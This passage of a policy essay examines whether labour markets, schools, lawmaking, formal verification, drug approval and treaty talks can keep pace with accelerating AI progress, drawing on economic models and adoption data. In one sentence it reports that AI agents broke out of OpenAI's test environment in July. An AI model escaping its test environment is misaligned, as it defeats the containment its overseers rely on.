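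Other evidence from that year showed no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Their study mostly covered people who already had jobs. A firm can stop hiring beginners without visibly harming its existing staff, and it may truthfully tell the Census Bureau that AI has not changed its headcount. If the Stanford result is right, AI has begun to shrink these occupations the way Chinese imports shrank American factories, by reducing the hiring of new workers.

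Some firms act much faster. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer workers (AI Frontiers, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 2026). A firm can't make a cut that large through retirements alone. Companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but if many firms made similar cuts, workers would lose their jobs long before they could retrain.

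### Schools

Pupils adopted AI faster than their schools did. RAND found that in 2025 about half of American students, and about half of their English, maths and science teachers, used AI for school. But only 45% of head teachers said their school or district had a policy on it, and more than 80% of students said that teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for their work. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of undergraduates using AI for assessed work rose from 53% in its 2024 survey to 88% in its 2025 survey.

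A teacher can respond to cheating with AI by the next term. Many American universities went back to handwritten exams. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue answer booklets at the University of California, Berkeley had risen by 80% over two academic years. A determined government can also bring AI into schools quickly. Estonia announced a national programme in February 2025 and began giving AI tools to about 20,000 pupils that September.

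Changing what all pupils learn takes far longer. England's government began a review of the national curriculum in July 2024 and received the final report in November 2025. It plans to publish the new curriculum by spring 2027, and schools are due to start teaching it in September 2028, almost six years after ChatGPT's launch. Between publication and first teaching, publishers need time to write textbooks and teachers need time to prepare lessons. A child who starts secondary school in September 2028 will normally leave education or training at 18, in 2035.

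If AI progress speeds up, the curriculum will be further behind AI by the time teaching starts. Much of the curriculum will probably still be useful, since children need to read and do arithmetic whatever AI can do. The loss is larger in subjects such as computing, where a syllabus may describe a job that no longer exists by the time pupils leave school.

It also takes years to find out whether AI helps or harms learning. Researchers can measure within weeks whether a chatbot improves essays, but they have to wait until children who use one grow up to learn whether they can write without it as adults.

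### Economic models in which speed is a cost

Once secondary schools rely on chatbots, it may be impossible to remove them, even if it later becomes clear that they harm learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives this example and models how fast an economy should adopt a new technology when some uses cannot be reversed.

They assume that the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and one would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not then return to the old one. The harm in each sector is between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology, and it grows as the technology improves. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so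 society can extend the technology to riskier sectors. The chance of a disaster falls to about 13% after 10 uneventful years and about 3% after 40.

In this example, the best policy is to adopt the new technology very slowly, reaching full adoption after about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster technical progress is therefore a reason to adopt more slowly, because it makes an irreversible mistake more harmful.

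This result depends heavily on how the model values the distant future. The model discounts future losses by 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. If the harm is smaller than what the sector produces, faster progress becomes a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about harms at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely.

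In their model, the effect of a uniform speedup depends on how people learn about harms. If AI progress is 1.25 times as fast and harms therefore come to light 1.25 times as fast, society reaches the same level of confidence in 8 years instead of 10. If people learn from long studies of pupils and patients, they still need 10 years, and firms will have adopted more capable systems by then. Firms also bear only part of the harm they cause, so in the model they adopt AI too early even without a speedup.

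*Inefficient Automation*, by Beraja and Zorzi, reaches a similar conclusion using a model without a disaster. Workers who lose their jobs to automation eventually find others, but it takes time and they lose some of their skills. Their income is lowest in the first years, and they cannot borrow enough against later earnings to cover those years. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. The government can tax automation, but it cannot fully compensate the workers.

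Under these assumptions, automation is too fast even for a government that does not care about inequality. When the two economists fitted the model to American data, half of the transition took 16 years without intervention, and the best policy lengthened this to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. If a speedup by a factor of 1.25 carried over fully to automation, it would cut the 16 years to 12.8, even further from the 22 years under the best policy.

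The gains from slowing automation are modest. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%. A government could give displaced workers the same benefit by paying them an average of about $20,000 each, though this would cost far more than the United States now spends to help workers hurt by trade. With good enough insurance, there would be no case for slowing automation.

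Some economists think rich countries already protect workers well enough to cope with faster growth. Project Syndicate's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026) acknowledges that faster change makes it harder for dismissed workers to find new jobs. But it welcomes productivity growth of 5% or 6% a year, about twice the peak of the 1990s, arguing that modern welfare states are much better prepared than Britain was for the Industrial Revolution. The China shock casts doubt on this view, because American welfare payments replaced only a small part of the income that exposed areas lost.

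### The view that AI spreads slowly anyway

All of this assumes that faster research leads to faster disruption. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separated inventing a method, building products with it and changing how organisations work, and argued that organisational change determines how quickly disruption happens. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their staff. On this view, a laboratory can work twice as fast without making hospitals or law firms change twice as fast.

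In August 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument with numbers in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. By his estimate, a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid demonstration. Hype can spread within a year, as when "AI agents" went from nothing in mid-2025 to advertisements all over San Francisco's buses. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, hardware takes longer, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

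The mathematics of autumn 2026 is evidence against the first of these time scales, at least where a computer can check the result. The adoption figures fit the others better. The Census measure rose by 7.3 percentage points in the 11 months to October 2026. If it kept rising at that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by the end of 2029 and nine tenths by about the start of 2035, a little over 12 years after ChatGPT's launch. That is somewhat faster than 20 years, but using AI takes much less change than reorganising a business around it.

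Adoption has also followed firms' own plans quite closely. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 19.8% in early May, and it had passed 22% by October. Firms made that forecast before the big advances of 2026, which apparently did not speed up adoption much.

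If adoption keeps to calendar time in this way, a uniform speedup harms workers much less. When a model arrives six months early, the share of businesses using AI is about 4 percentage points lower than it would have been on the original date, and most job losses come roughly when they would have come anyway. But people would also have to wait for many of the benefits, including some of the medical ones that Bostrom counts in favour of hurrying.

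Slow adoption protects workers only until their employer adopts AI. A business may take years to buy its first AI product, connect it to its records and train its staff, but its supplier can then replace the underlying model overnight. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's records already pay for AI, so improvements can reach them almost as fast as developers release them. If adoption continues at the pace in the Census data, the share of all American businesses that have adopted AI will grow by about 8 percentage points a year. Some risks don't depend on adoption by businesses, such as when AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July.

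## Whether AI tools can shorten the slow processes

Laws, treaties, power plants and vaccines involve some work that AI already does quickly, such as reading documents, comparing options and writing drafts. If officials, engineers and diplomats hand this work to AI, their processes might speed up along with it. The time saved depends mainly on how much of each process is work of this kind.

### Amdahl's law

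In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The rest takes as long as before and soon accounts for most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies to any process done in steps. If the steps that take up a share *p* of the total time become *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

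Suppose a law takes 40 months, 10 of them for drafting and analysis. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes one month and the law takes 31, making the whole process about 1.29 times as fast. Even if AI did the drafting and analysis instantly, the law would still take 30 months, and the process would be only about 1.33 times as fast. Those 30 months may be needed to win people's consent, earn their trust, test something physically or wait for a fixed date.

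If AI progress speeds up by a factor of *k*, a process must also become *k* times faster to keep pace. Even if AI tools made analysis instant, that would require analysis to take up at least 1 − 1/*k* of the process's current time. That share is a fifth if AI progress runs 1.25 times as fast, half if it runs twice as fast, and nine tenths if it runs ten times as fast.

A smaller gain can still be useful. In the earlier example, a 30-month response had to fit into a 36-month window, and it came late if AI progress sped up by a factor of more than 1.2. If a quarter of the response is analysis and AI makes that quarter ten times faster, the response takes a little over 23 months and arrives in time for any speedup up to a factor of 1.55. That is more than enough for a speedup of 1.25, but it would make almost no difference if AI progress sped up 90-fold or more, as Hammond forecasts.

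The formula assumes that faster work at one step does not lengthen the next, but it can. For example, Mythos Preview found possible flaws in open-source software far faster than people could check them.

### Proofs about software

AI has shortened work most in *formal verification*, proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The best-known verified program is seL4, a small program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps its applications apart. Few software companies could afford the work of verifying it, which *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

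In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Passing such a test means only that no input has crashed the program yet. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input up to a certain size could crash it. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found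 and fixed hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that this makes proofs an ideal task for a language model, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The same method worked in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, while a community of mathematicians had been working on one since 2024.

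Claude's guarantees for the 123 libraries are narrow. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. A library that cannot crash may still give a wrong answer, and Claude could not prove some targets at all. The seL4 team proved something much stronger, that the program does what its specification requires, so Claude's few weeks can't be compared directly with the team's 20 person-years. Work on seL4 is still slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, finished the proof of correct behaviour for one family of processors in 2024, but did not finish the proof that applications can't learn each other's secrets until August 2026.

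Other teams soon went beyond crashes and RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything a complete x86 program does as it runs on Linux. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported a proof that the code behind the messaging app Signal has important security properties. The team's agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves.

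Those definitions are becoming the slow part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs take less work, the bottleneck moves to stating the right property and modelling the system correctly. The company Succinct likewise reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. If writing and checking the specification takes one person-year of a 20-person-year project, even instant proofs can reduce the total labour by at most a factor of 20.

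Mistakes also survive outside the proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) found five vulnerabilities in cryptographic code from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026) describes a test that ran a verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

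A verification job that once took years now takes weeks, and it will probably keep getting faster as models improve. Verification therefore moves at nearly the pace of AI wherever people can state precisely what they want. But the verified code still has to be installed, and on a hospital scanner it faces the same wait as a patch. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, by astrangeattractor, lists the possibility that nobody adopts the verified code as one reason verification has not spread.

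### Writing rules and reading replies

AI can draft a regulation almost as quickly as it can draft a proof, but no program can check whether the regulation is lawful or wise. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and wanted to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. Staff heard that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. The department's chief lawyer reportedly told them that the rules only had to be "good enough".

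The *Washington Post* had reported in July 2025 on a similar tool for finding federal regulations to abolish. The US housing department used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee said it had misread the law in several places. Neither case was a controlled trial, so it is hard to compare these drafts and decisions with those of experienced lawyers.

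An American agency normally has to publish its proposal, give the public a month or two to comment, answer the serious objections and defend its reasons in court. AI-written drafts could make those reasons harder to defend. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that agencies will struggle to explain decisions they made with AI. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn such decisions. Suppose a rule takes 31 months with AI instead of 40, and an agency that loses in court spends a year there and then another 31 months redoing the rule. If AI raises the chance of losing by more than about 21 percentage points, the agency can expect to lose more time than it saves.

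Britain has better evidence on using AI to read responses to public consultations. A government team built a tool called Consult, which identifies the main themes in the responses and sorts each response under them. Its first live test, in 2025, covered more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the sorting, and the tool scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Later that year it sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the result.

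An AI tool that sorts consultation replies into themes can score well on average and still miss the most important reply, such as one from an engineer who has noticed a fatal flaw in the proposal, because that reply may not fit any theme. The tool also doesn't shorten the longest step, the period for replies, which in Britain often lasts about 12 weeks so that people have time to hear about the consultation and respond. If analysis takes another 8 weeks and AI cuts it to one, the consultation takes 13 weeks instead of 20.

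### Permits and medicines

The British government also tested AI on planning records, which many councils keep as old paper documents and maps. In trials at three councils in 2025, a tool called Extract turned each record into usable data in about three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. The tool removes a tedious job, but councils still have to consult neighbours and decide whether to allow each building.

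Software has cut one much longer delay. Before a power plant can connect to the grid, engineers have to study how it would affect the network. The grid operator for much of the central United States said in 2025 that automated software had reproduced in 10 days a study that originally took almost two years. However, if the developer is also waiting five years for a gas turbine, a faster study may not get the plant running any sooner, because the two waits overlap and the turbine arrives last.

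In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that a scientist testing its new AI tool had done in minutes work that used to take three days. Two months later, FDA employees told CNN that the tool, named Elsa, sometimes invented studies. Again, nobody had run a controlled trial of the tool. But even a perfect tool for reviewers would not bring most drugs to patients much sooner. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated in 2021 that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from its first human trial to approval, of which the regulator's review took 1.3 years. An instant review would make the process 1.14 times as fast. The rest of the time goes mostly to trials, in which researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results.

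### Help with reaching agreement

Researchers have tested AI more rigorously on consent than on drafting or permits, even though consent looks like the hardest thing to speed up. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. People in Britain, usually in groups of five, privately wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people.

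In 75 of the groups, members compared the machine's statement with a human mediator's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this is weak evidence about professional diplomats. Groups also moved closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This did not happen when people only read one another's opinions, without a mediator.

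The machine wrote its statements within seconds, while a human mediator needed several minutes. But a round still took about 15 minutes, because people had to write, read and rank. The system could not check facts, so badly informed participants could lead it to write a badly informed statement. Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Views shifted in a common direction on five of its nine questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of those five, and views on Brexit did not move.

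The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that few other experiments have tested such tools. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation. This is a fair point, particularly for treaties, because negotiators who meet for years learn whom they can believe.

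The participants also spoke only for themselves. The Russian delegates in Geneva answered to Moscow, and better drafting would not have changed their instructions. The problem also arises within a single country. American judges have been trying to write court rules for AI, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the project has nearly been shelved because of objections about the burden on lawyers and disputes over how to define AI.

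AI speeds up bargaining when both sides already want a deal. In a pilot with 89 suppliers, Walmart had a chatbot negotiate contract terms and reached agreement with 64% of them, compared with a target of 20%. The negotiations still took 11 days on average.

A more ambitious idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is to let AI delegates bargain for governments. The delegates could exchange secrets, work out an agreement, report only the terms and forget the rest. This might help with treaties on AI, since each side fears that inspections would expose its technology. But each government would first have to trust that the other side's delegate forgets what it learned. Engineers would need years to prove that it does, much as they would with monitoring devices on chips.

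### How the Covid-19 vaccines arrived within a year

People can also shorten a process by doing several steps at once, even if no single step gets faster. The Covid-19 vaccines are the best example. Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine to go from the laboratory to approval was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December.

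Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within two days of the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence, but the FDA did not authorise the vaccine until 18 December, 342 days after publication. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days, or about 0.6% of the total.

Developers saved time by starting each step before finishing the previous one. Moderna began its second stage of trials in May, while it was still monitoring volunteers from the first, and began the third in July. Several regulators read the data as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application. Governments paid for factories and ordered doses before anybody knew which vaccines would work, and some of that money was bound to go to waste. Australia, for instance, ordered 51 million doses of the University of Queensland's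 vaccine and cancelled the order in December 2020 because the vaccine caused false positives on HIV tests.

Some steps could not be shortened or overlapped. Moderna's final trial took 16 weeks to produce its first results. Volunteers had to wait four weeks between doses, and then enough of them had to catch Covid-19 for researchers to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Enrolling 30,000 people made the cases add up faster, but no number of volunteers could shorten the wait between doses. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the volunteers. The two-day design was possible only because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which protein to target.

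Governments can overlap steps in the same way. The EU requested technical standards before it had finished the AI Act, though the standards were late. Suppose hiring and training an agency's staff takes up the last 12 months of the 40-month law. Doing this while parliament is still debating would save up to 12 months, more than any drafting tool could, but the government may end up paying people to enforce a law that never passes.

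AI reduces the work needed for some of this preparation. Officials could have it draft laws for a dozen possible dangers in advance, then update the relevant draft when a warning comes. Nearly all of the drafting and analysis would be done before the warning, though most of the drafts would go unused.

### Getting the tools to officials

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building tools for better decisions before the most rapid progress begins. They suggest AI assistants that check claims and arguments in real time, forecasters that outperform the best human forecasters, policy advisers, and tutors that keep politicians informed. Developers could also collect specialised data and prepare well-defined questions now, so that new models are useful to governments as soon as they exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that having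 such help even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable once events move fast.

They also want governments to remove their own obstacles to using AI. When they were writing, American and British officials in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments could waive some of their restrictions, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies covering future models, and start training staff before the advice really matters.

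In a uniform speedup, these tools also arrive earlier, but officials do not necessarily learn to use them faster. Suppose an AI tool that gives good policy advice arrives at month 20, government takes 18 months to adopt it, and the danger comes at month 60. Officials then have 22 months to use it. If AI progress runs 1.25 times as fast, the tool arrives at month 16 and the danger at month 48, which leaves them 14 months. If early preparation cut adoption to 6 months, they would have 26 months, compared with 22 without the speedup.

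So far, governments have adopted AI slowly. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 37% were using AI, typically for only one or two purposes. In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. A separate evaluation by the business department found no evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Newer models can do much more, but they don't remove obstacles to adoption such as old computer systems and rules about confidential data.

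Adopting AI too readily is also dangerous. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report on the welfare system that it had used AI to help write. The government had published the report without noticing that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a judge, which an academic later pointed out. False references are easy to check, but a forecast about an unfamiliar technology may look just as convincing and be impossible to check until it is too late. Officials under pressure to match the speed of AI will probably check less.

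Honest and accurate advice may still go unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology. They might likewise prefer an AI model that agrees with them.

The people a rule is meant to restrain can use the same tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to be good at finding loopholes and playing opponents off against one another. Companies could use it to write longer objections, bring more lawsuits and redesign a product to fall just outside a definition. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fakes repeated the same text, which made them easier to spot, but AI can make each one different. An agency that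 uses a tool to read comments ten times as fast saves no time if it receives ten times as many. The leading AI companies would have a particular advantage, because they can use models they have not released to anyone else, including the regulator.

### Which processes could keep pace

The table sorts the steps of the slow processes by whether AI could plausibly speed them up at its own pace.

| Process | Could become AI-paced | Would keep calendar time |
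|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Experiments with a clear score, checkable proofs | Judging ambiguous evidence, deciding whether to trust a system |
| Laws and rules | Analysis, drafting, sorting replies | Votes, elections, time for people to object |
| Regulatory skill | Running tests, searching records | Earning companies' trust, seeing how systems behave in use |
| Treaties | Drafting, comparing proposals | Governments' consent, ratification, installing monitoring devices |
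| Public understanding | Answering people's questions | Voters' attention, election dates |
| Defences | Finding software flaws, writing patches and proofs | Planned shutdowns, vaccine trials, manufacturing |
| Hardware | Chip design, grid studies | Building factories, turbines and power lines |
| Work and schools | Tutoring, finding vacancies | Moving house, required training hours, children growing up |

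Only a few processes could keep pace with AI from start to finish. The most likely is the repair of browsers and cloud services, followed by automated safety research on problems with a clear score. In both, somebody can verify the result quickly and act on it without asking many other people.

AI tools could speed up lawmaking by perhaps a quarter or a third if drafting and analysis now take about a quarter of the time, and by more if governments prepare in advance. That would keep up with a modest increase in the rate of AI progress but not a doubling. The tools would help less with treaties, since drafting was never what held governments back in Geneva. Clinical trials and power line construction would speed up only a little, at least until robots can do much of the building.

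It is harder to say how much AI tools can speed up public understanding. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. An AI tutor could teach a voter about AI policy in an evening, so learning might become much faster. But the voter still has to want to spend an evening on it, and very few Americans count AI among their main concerns.

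Some of the delays in the right-hand column exist only because rules require them. A legislature could cut a 12-week consultation to two weeks, or let an agency skip it in an emergency. Either change would save more time than using AI to sort the replies, but people with the least spare time, such as volunteers who maintain free software or nurses who work shifts, would be the first to miss a shorter deadline.
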